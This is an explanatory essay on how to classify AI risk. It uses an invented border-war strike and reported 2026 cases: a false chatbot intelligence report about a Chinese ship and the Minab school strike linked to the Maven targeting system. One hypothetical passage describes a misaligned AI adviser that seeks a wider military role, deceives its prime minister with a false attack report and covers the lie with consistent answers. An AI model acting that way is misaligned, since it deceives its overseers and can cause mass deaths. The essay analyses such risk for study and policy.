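# Whether a catastrophe caused by people who trusted AI counts as AI risk

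## The question, and the difference between accident, misuse and structural risk

AI risk usually means the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, from a fatal road crash to human extinction. Most writing on the subject starts with an AI system that pursues its own goal, or with a person who uses AI to hurt others. But officials and officers already consult AI advisers, meaning any AI system whose output a person uses to make a decision, from a chatbot to a military targeting system. An official or officer could cause a disaster by acting in good faith on such advice. Researchers disagree about whether that would count as AI risk and, if so, which kind. Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of a few terms, which an invented example can help explain.

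### One strike, four explanations

Two countries dispute a border province. One night the northern country's missile launchers leave their garrison. The southern army's AI system analyzes satellite images and intercepted messages and produces an assessment that a northern attack may be hours away. The southern prime minister reads it and orders a strike on the launchers. The north retaliates, and within a week several hundred thousand people are dead.

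Suppose the assessment was an unintentional error. The launchers were on their way to an exercise that the north had announced in a letter to the southern foreign ministry. Nobody had passed the letter on, and the system classified the movement as an attack. Neither its makers nor the prime minister wanted a false alarm. This is accident risk, the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers and users did not intend.

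Or suppose the prime minister had decided months earlier to go to war for the province, and used the system to pick the targets and the night of the attack. The system did what she asked. This would be misuse risk, the risk of harm from a person using AI for a harmful purpose.

The assessment could also have been sound. It put the chance of an attack at one in three, which was about right on the evidence, and included a note that a day's watching would settle the matter. The prime minister did not think she had a day, because the north had automated much of its command and her generals believed it could launch within minutes of a decision. If she waited, her country might lose its missiles on the ground. The north had in fact moved its launchers because it feared a strike like hers. This is a case of structural risk, which arises when AI changes the incentives and pressures people act under,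 or when those pressures shape how people build and use AI.

Finally, the system may have misled her. In this case it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers and users did not intend. Training had left it with a drive to widen its own role in military command, and a war would widen that role. It had worked out from the images that the launchers were on exercise, but it reported an attack anyway. When analysts asked follow-up questions, it gave answers that fitted the report. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them.

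Whether one deception amounts to loss of control depends on what happens next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, counts it as loss of control only when systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If engineers found the fault the next morning and switched the system off, that would be misalignment without loss of control, however many people had died. The report also describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. This can happen without any system having a hidden goal.

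An investigator arriving the next morning could not tell whether the system had made an honest error or deceived the leader, because either would leave a false assessment, a leader who believed it and an order with her signature. Checking the assessment's reasoning might not help. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues give an example of misalignment in which a system's confident answers stand up to human scrutiny although the system "knows" they are wrong. They use "know" broadly. They count a harmful output as misaligned if the reason for it was present in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words and researchers could find it only by reading the model's internal activity. They call the output a mistake if the reason lay in surroundings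 the system had no access to, such as a letter that nobody forwarded. The evidence needed to distinguish deception from error is therefore mostly inside the system, and a government at war may not have the time or access to extract it. A series of false alarms that all erred in the same direction would be suspicious, but unbalanced training data can also produce that pattern.

### Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument

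*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article by two political scientists, did much to make the word "structural" common in this field. At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both categories but objected that each covers only the last step in a causal chain, the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it. An analyst who focuses on that step will recommend more careful engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. But the causes usually go further back. Technology changes people's incentives, and it can do so while working exactly as designed in the hands of people who mean no harm. Someone who wants to prevent the harm should therefore also ask what put pressure on the person who took the last step.

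That pressure can run in two directions. AI may change the situation that decision-makers face. If it helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, for instance, the second state would have reason to fire early in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system took part. Other writers describe this effect by calling AI a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. Existing rivalries also affect what people do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected his country to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed."

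To tell when structure matters, they propose asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would have lowered the risk much. If so, accident or misuse is a good enough description. If the risk would stay roughly the same, they recommend looking at the structure, as someone studying avalanches might ask why the slope became so steep instead of which skier set it off. In the invented crisis, most of the danger of the planned war would disappear if the prime minister did not want the province, and forwarding the letter would prevent the honest error. But when fear of a faster rival drives the decision, a replacement prime minister would hear the same generals and have the same few minutes, though she might still resist the pressure. The test depends on how large a reduction counts as "much", which nobody has specified.

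*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, interprets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument as a perspective rather than a fixed list of risks. On that reading, an accident or a case of misuse can also have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own two examples support this reading, perhaps more than they intended.

### The railways of 1914

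The first example is the outbreak of the First World War. Armies went to the front by train, and the trains did what their builders intended. According to a blog post from the UK's National Archives, every unit had to leave at a set hour on a set train, and planners could change nothing once mobilisation had begun. Governments also believed that whichever power mobilised first could strike first, and might win before the other side was ready. A leader who wanted peace therefore took a serious risk by pausing to negotiate.

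Historians disagree about how much the railways explain the war. A. J. P. Taylor held that railway timetables "imposed" it on Europe's statesmen. Bruno Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the same archive, also presents the view that conflicting alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst. Contributors to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of diplomacy, are still debating Fritz Fischer's thesis that Germany bore primary responsibility. If Fischer was right, 1914 looks more like the prime minister's planned war, with the railways as an instrument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge the dispute, but their argument requires only that a technology can narrow leaders' choices while working properly, and the timetables support that.

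### The Uber crash of 2018

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited reports that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but that engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency braking because an over-sensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. On this account, more capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

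The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry later that year, and its findings only partly fit this account. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. So the system did misinterpret its surroundings, which makes this an accident in the plainest sense.

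The story of the brakes is also more complicated. Uber had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Both companies gave NTSB investigators technical reasons for disabling it: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Uber's own software waited one second before responding to an emergency because the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. That worry is closer to the motive Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, though it is a safety concern as well as a commercial one.

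NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The investigators concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Taken literally, the one-agent test makes this an ordinary failure by one person. Yet the agency also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had removed the second operator from its cars and seldom checked the video of the one who remained. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal reported in *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver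 in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). A different operator might well have saved this pedestrian without much changing the chance of a similar death. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worded their test for levels of risk, and it can give a different answer for a single event.

### Why the label matters

How a risk is classified can decide who works on it. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, then set the last two aside. They expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe harm from mistakes, and they think structural risks call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to supply. Those are reasonable grounds for a company's technical plan, but the plan then leaves out both the honest error and the strike ordered for fear of a faster rival, even though Shah and colleagues name military use as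 one of two settings where a mistake could most plausibly do severe harm. The planned war may also fall outside the plan, because they define misuse as harm against the developer's intent, and a defence contractor sells such systems for planning wars. Of the four versions, only the deception is clearly covered. A funder who adopted the same scope would pay for methods of detecting a deceptive model but leave others to fund a hotline between the two capitals.

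The same four headings were still in use this year. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools AI systems use to act on their own, describes the structural risks of such systems as mostly theoretical so far. Whether that is true of AI more widely depends on how one classifies cases like the Uber crash.

A catastrophe caused by a well-meaning official who trusts AI too much is especially hard to classify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents to include the results of human decisions as well as AI ones, provided nobody realised what would follow. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) treats reliance on AI for judgements under uncertainty first as misuse of a tool, and then as part of a structural risk. An objection raised in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* is that negligence belongs somewhere between accident and misuse.

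Who faces prosecution can depend on which link in the causal chain is chosen. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the Tempe crash. The police were still investigating that November, according to Insurance Journal.

Forecasts also depend on definitions. Suppose two people estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. They could agree on how likely every kind of war is and still give different estimates, because one attributes a war that began with a misread AI assessment to AI and the other doesn't.

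### Four questions to ask of a case

Because the labels overlap, it is easier to start with the facts: who made the final decision, whether the AI's output was wrong, whose goal the outcome served, and whether it would have happened without AI. For the invented strike, the answers are as follows.

| Version | Final decision | AI output wrong? | Goal served | Without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Prime minister | Yes | Nobody's | Probably no strike |
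| Planned war | Prime minister | No, it did as she asked | The prime minister's | Probably war anyway, perhaps later |
| Fear of a faster rival | Prime minister | No | Nobody's | Strike less likely |
| Deception | Prime minister | Yes, deliberately | The AI system's | Probably no strike |

The answer to the first question is the same in all four versions, because each has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. A person decided in every case, so we cannot tell what kind of risk this was from that alone. The question about goals separates the honest error from the deception, and an investigator will find it the hardest to answer.

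The question about a world without AI is whether AI was a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. The answer depends on what would have replaced the AI. A tired human analyst who had not seen the letter might have misread the same launchers. The answer also depends on whose AI is removed. If fear of a faster rival drove the strike, removing the prime minister's own AI adviser changes little, because she was hurrying in response to the automated command across the border.

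## The false AI report about a Chinese ship, spring 2026

An event much like the invented honest error took place in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran. Officers across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and they began planning to intercept it. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Almost everything publicly known about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNN.

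### From a chatbot query to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and used AI twice, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's story. The analyst first asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

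Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. They then called off the operation.

Some of these claims have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the passage in which CNN attributes them:

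| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The most quoted line about the episode is one unnamed person's opinion. CNN itself wrote, more mildly, that an operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict".

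Several outlets lost these distinctions when they retold the story. ynet attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst found the error, whereas CNN credits officials who were examining the analyst's work. Global Times' *CNN爆料* (2026) says the ship was taking the parts to Iran, but CNN did not say where it was bound, as the AFP summary in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out.

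### What nobody has made public

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, an article for the AI news publication Transformer, adds that it is not known exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how officials discovered the error.

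How officials discovered that the report was false probably matters most, but the published facts fit either of two explanations. Perhaps the military always traces a report to its sources before an armed boarding, in which case a routine safeguard worked, though later than anyone would like. Or perhaps one official happened to be suspicious that day, and the next false report will get through.

The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the episode when the news broke. A defence official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and is committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, but would not discuss specific reports or alleged plans (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). China had not yet commented. President Trump barred CNN and two other outlets from the White House the same day over what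 he called fake news, without saying whether this story was a reason.

Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, which IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes at length, also covers a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The letter only weakly corroborates the incident, because the senators cite public reports and refer only to a "potential AI-hallucination".

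### How close this came to an existential catastrophe

Keating calls the episode a "very different sort of AI-enabled existential risk scenario" from the ones widely covered in the news that month, in which a superintelligent system makes decisions that endanger people. In this episode, people would have made the decision with help from an AI that was wrong.

The difference is real, but the incident would have been existential only if the boarding had gone ahead, China had responded with force, and the fighting had grown into a nuclear war large enough to end most of humanity's prospects. The first part of that sequence has a precedent from 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. US Navy ships shadowed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. China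 was furious, but nobody fired. That is only mildly reassuring about 2026, because China had a far stronger navy by then and the Americans were preparing an armed boarding in the middle of a war.

### Bad intelligence before AI

In the Yinhe case, American intelligence misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo without a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She said such officers leave out the uncertainty in their data and do not ask where it came from. According to Global Times, Chinese social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own old failings, citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and the bombing of the al-Shifa factory in Sudan.

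In August 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa medicine factory because officials believed it was also producing an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample collected secretly near the site. Nobody has published proof that the factory made chemical weapons, and in 1999 the US government unfroze the owner's assets after he sued.

Analysts across the American intelligence agencies had months to assess Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Much of what they believed about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence was handling him, and the American analysts had not questioned him themselves. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

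In two famous nuclear false alarms, by contrast, a machine was wrong and people caught the error. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and judged the alarm false within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflecting off clouds triggered its sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. Keating suggests that Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they ask for a human in the loop.

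Some of these mistakes did harm and others did not, and whether a machine made the error does not explain the difference. The officers of 1979 could consult a second set of instruments, and Petrov had good reasons to doubt the warning he received. At al-Shifa and in Iraq, officials acted without an independent check that could have settled the matter, or without waiting for one. So the useful question about the chatbot is whether it made such a check less likely.

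### What the chatbot changed

Unlike Petrov, who knew he was looking at a machine's output, the officers who planned the boarding apparently did not know that AI was involved, since officials learned of its part only when they examined the report. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to overlook problems the machine does not flag. That description fits the analyst but not the officers, who trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Training the officers to be wary of machines would have done little good, because they had no sign that a machine was involved.

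The report's familiar layout seems to have made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, as Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain. When a person had to write every such report by hand, the finished document was at least a rough sign that someone had spent time with the sources. A chatbot can produce the same layout in seconds from a conclusion that nobody has examined.

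Schneider worries mainly that AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment," as she told Keating, and harder to see where the data came from. Hidden sourcing was already a problem with Curveball, but he was a real person, and investigators could eventually question him and find the holes in his story. A chatbot can produce a claim that has no source. We do not know whether this one invented the cargo or misread an ambiguous entry. A tired analyst could make the same misreading, since many goods with nuclear uses also have ordinary industrial ones.

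AI may also have made the error spread faster, but no published account gives the time the analyst took to get from the first query to a circulated report, or the time the same work would have taken by hand.

Scale is a better-supported concern. The Jerusalem Post reports that an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which defence secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026, aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. If access to these models tempts competent intelligence officers to skip the sources, many more officers could do bad work than before.

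AI was not the reason the military was ready to board a Chinese ship during a war, or willing to prepare on the basis of one report. A single near miss is also not enough to judge whether AI has made intelligence worse overall. We would need to know how many reports analysts now write with AI, how many of those are wrong, and how often analysts are wrong without it. Nobody has published those figures. AI may prevent more errors of this kind than it causes.

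### Which kind of risk it was

On the four questions, the incident looks most like the honest error in the invented crisis. Officers prepared the boarding and officials stopped it, so people made the decisions throughout. The AI's output was wrong, according to CNN's sources, and as far as anyone has reported, it served nobody's goal. Without the chatbot, this alarm would probably not have gone out, though, as with the prime minister's launchers, that depends on what a human analyst would have concluded from the same manifest.

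Misalignment in Google DeepMind's broad sense is still possible. Nobody has released the chatbot's inputs, or even the model's name, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had the correct information about the ship.

Someone who sees this incident as an accident will want models that misidentify cargo less often and flag uncertain answers. Such models would help, but people tend to check a reliable system less, so the remaining errors may get further before anyone notices. Experiments on automation bias have tested this possibility.

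In the structural account, the pressure on the analyst's employers matters. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in military AI in case it has to fight China. Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and the senators complain that his department treats governance as an obstacle. Schuler notes that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. We can only guess whether any of this affected the analyst, because we don't know which tool the analyst used or why. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test gives the same split result as it did for the Uber crash. A more careful analyst would have prevented this alarm without much changing the chance of another.

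The other accounts are less useful here. Nothing suggests that the analyst meant harm, so the usual measures against misuse would not address the problem unless carelessness counts as misuse. People kept control throughout, so loss of control is a concern for a future in which no one can assess a manifest without AI. If AI is a risk factor for war, a direct line between the two navies would be worth having whatever the source of the next false report. Keating mentions a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. It would not have applied here because no AI had authority over anything.

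The most promising remedy is probably a rule about sources, because tracing the claim back seems to have stopped the operation. The senators want standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", a standard no agency meets for human errors. A label on every report that used AI is easier to require, but it won't help readers much once most reports carry one. It would be more useful to link each claim to the document behind it, and to have a second analyst open those documents before anyone plans an armed operation. This takes time, and if the cargo had been real, the delay might have let it through. But cargo ships are slow, so officers tracking one at sea can usually spare a few hours to read its manifest, whereas Petrov had only minutes to decide.

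Someone would also have to enforce the rule. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, shortly before the analyst's report went out.

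## The strike on a school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The US military attacked over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, and critics soon blamed AI for the deaths. Reporters have since traced the error to an intelligence record that was years out of date. Maven may have passed that false record on correctly and very fast, whereas the chatbot in the Chinese ship episode produced a false claim itself.

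### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that it is fewer than 100 yards from the present base. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, the Iranians fenced off the school, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had also had an online presence for years.

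The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

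Old satellite images, which many accounts also blame, can't be the whole explanation. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. If the military's image dated from about 2019, it should have shown much the same, so perhaps it was of poorer quality or nobody looked at it closely.

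The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also draws on CNN, gives the reason as "expediency". Officers at Central Command then reportedly turned the DIA's data into coordinates without comparing it with current images.

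Two more checks might have saved the school. The first is target vetting, an optional step in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The second is a review by specialists in civilian harm, none of whom reviewed the site. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers across the department by roughly 90%, Erfan writes, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

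### What Maven does, and who approved the strike

Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it can suggest and rank targets and help staff choose fuel and munitions for a strike, reducing hours or days of work to minutes. A large language model inside Maven, reportedly Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike, scans and summarizes documents. A government legal brief later disclosed that the military also uses Elon Musk's Grok in Maven against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) in Foreign Policy In Focus.

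Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders authorize every strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a human made the final decision at Minab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

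Nobody has published evidence to the contrary. But a commander who opened the file would have seen a naval facility, and the approval step could have stopped the strike only if something had made the commander doubt the record. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

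### The dead, and the findings nobody has released

Reported death tolls differ, and the Associated Press (2026) found in July that no complete list of the dead was available. It also could not establish how many munitions hit the school. Livingstone mentions one Tomahawk cruise missile, and Erfan mentions two.

The early death counts are the highest. On 11 March the Washington Post (2026), citing Iranian state media, reported at least 175 dead, while *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under the age of 12. According to *Minab School Strike* (Shrivastav), a Bloomberg investigation in September put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed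 by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the most recent count, 156 dead, including 120 children.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated data. A general from outside Central Command took over the investigation. Central Command received the findings in April, and lawmakers demanded their release in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect nothing before the 3 November elections. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

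Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from leaks and reporters' reconstructions, and many of the sources have someone to protect. Officials may prefer to blame software, and a software company the data.

### What is disputed about AI's part

Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one failure among several, alongside outdated intelligence, stale imagery and the staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. If so, this was a case of automation bias. Several outlets made a much stronger claim. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), but the summary directly below it lists outdated intelligence and reduced civilian-harm staffing and does not mention AI.

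Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. This is compatible with what the officials told Bloomberg, because software can meet its specification while its users assume it does more.

Other sources think AI had little to do with the strike. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, among them former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

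The sources also disagree about how the building got onto the list for that day. Albergotti's sources think it was probably a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that the military had compiled over decades. But according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Both could be right if Maven drew its suggestions from the older list. Press accounts tend to leave this unclear, because some describe the 1,000 targets as suggested by AI and others describe them as struck with AI's help.

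The military may not be able to settle this itself. After a US air strike killed a student in Iraq in 2024, a senior official said the strikes had used AI targeting. A spokesperson has since told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, that the military cannot tell whether a specific strike relied on machine learning.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. This comparison, often cited in the debate, is probably irrelevant here because it measures how well software recognizes objects in images, and the military thought it already knew what the building at Minab was.

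People wrote the false label at Minab long before the strike, but in Gaza an AI system reportedly produced false labels itself. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to score Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people. His sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although they knew that roughly one in ten was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking sources. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also attributes Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians to errors in AI-generated intelligence.

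### Old data or too little time

Commentators disagree over whether to blame the database or the pace that AI made possible. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI carried it into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

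It helps to go through the chances to catch the error and ask whether AI made each of them worse.

| Chance to catch the error | What happened | Did AI make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran fences off the school, 2013–2016 | The DIA kept the military label | No |
| Analyst's note, 2019 | It stayed in a tool with no link to the target database | No |
| Warnings about old intelligence | Senior officials ignored them | Not as far as anyone has reported |
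| Optional vetting | Unclear whether anyone requested it | Unknown |
| Civilian-harm review | Nobody did one | No, the cause was staff cuts |
| Final preparation of targets | Staff did hours of work in minutes | Probably |
| Maven's output | No warning about the old data | Yes, if staff checked less because they expected one |

Most of the failures came before Maven was involved, and the same thing has happened without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency nearby but had the wrong location for it. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left about three years earlier. An intelligence officer doubted the target beforehand, but the strike went ahead.

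If the database entry had been correct, the strike would almost certainly not have happened, since military experts told Albergotti that a known school would have been taken off the list. The outcome without Maven is harder to judge. A Guard Corps naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would probably have been an early target in any American war with Iran, and in 2003 the US-led coalition fired about 500 cruise missiles at Iraq in a day without anything like Maven. But that war's planners had many months to prepare, whereas according to Erfan the order for an extensive assault on Iran came in the last days of February. Without Maven, Central Command might have hit fewer targets or started later, and either could have spared the school. It might also have hit just as many targets and checked them even less.

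The checking would not have taken very long. If an analyst needs an hour to compare one site with a current image and search for it online, 25 people could check a thousand targets in one working week. A military preparing for war can find 25 people, so the lack of time was partly a choice. Maven may have influenced that choice, because an hour of checking seems long when the rest of the work takes minutes.

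On the present evidence, the school was on the list because of the database, and the pace helps explain why nobody removed it at the end. But people gave a warning, apparently in time, and their superiors decided to go ahead, which weakens the case for blaming speed.

### The remedy was more AI

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The article also reports that the military uses more open-source information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

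Checking the site against business listings and commercial images would probably have caught the error at Minab, because those sources are independent of the DIA's database. A similar independent check showed that the missile alarm of 1979 was false. Software can run such checks on thousands of sites, which people had evidently failed to do.

Maven's new ability to flag stale data also gives staff a better reason to rely on it. Some of them reportedly expected it to do this before it could. Now that it can, they are more likely to treat a target with no warning as cleared, even if the target is a school that has no website and looks like a barracks from above. With the changes, staff rely less on a single old record and more on the software that checks it. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the human reviewers do with the time they save. None of the changes listed by The Yeshiva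 World would restore the civilian-harm staff.

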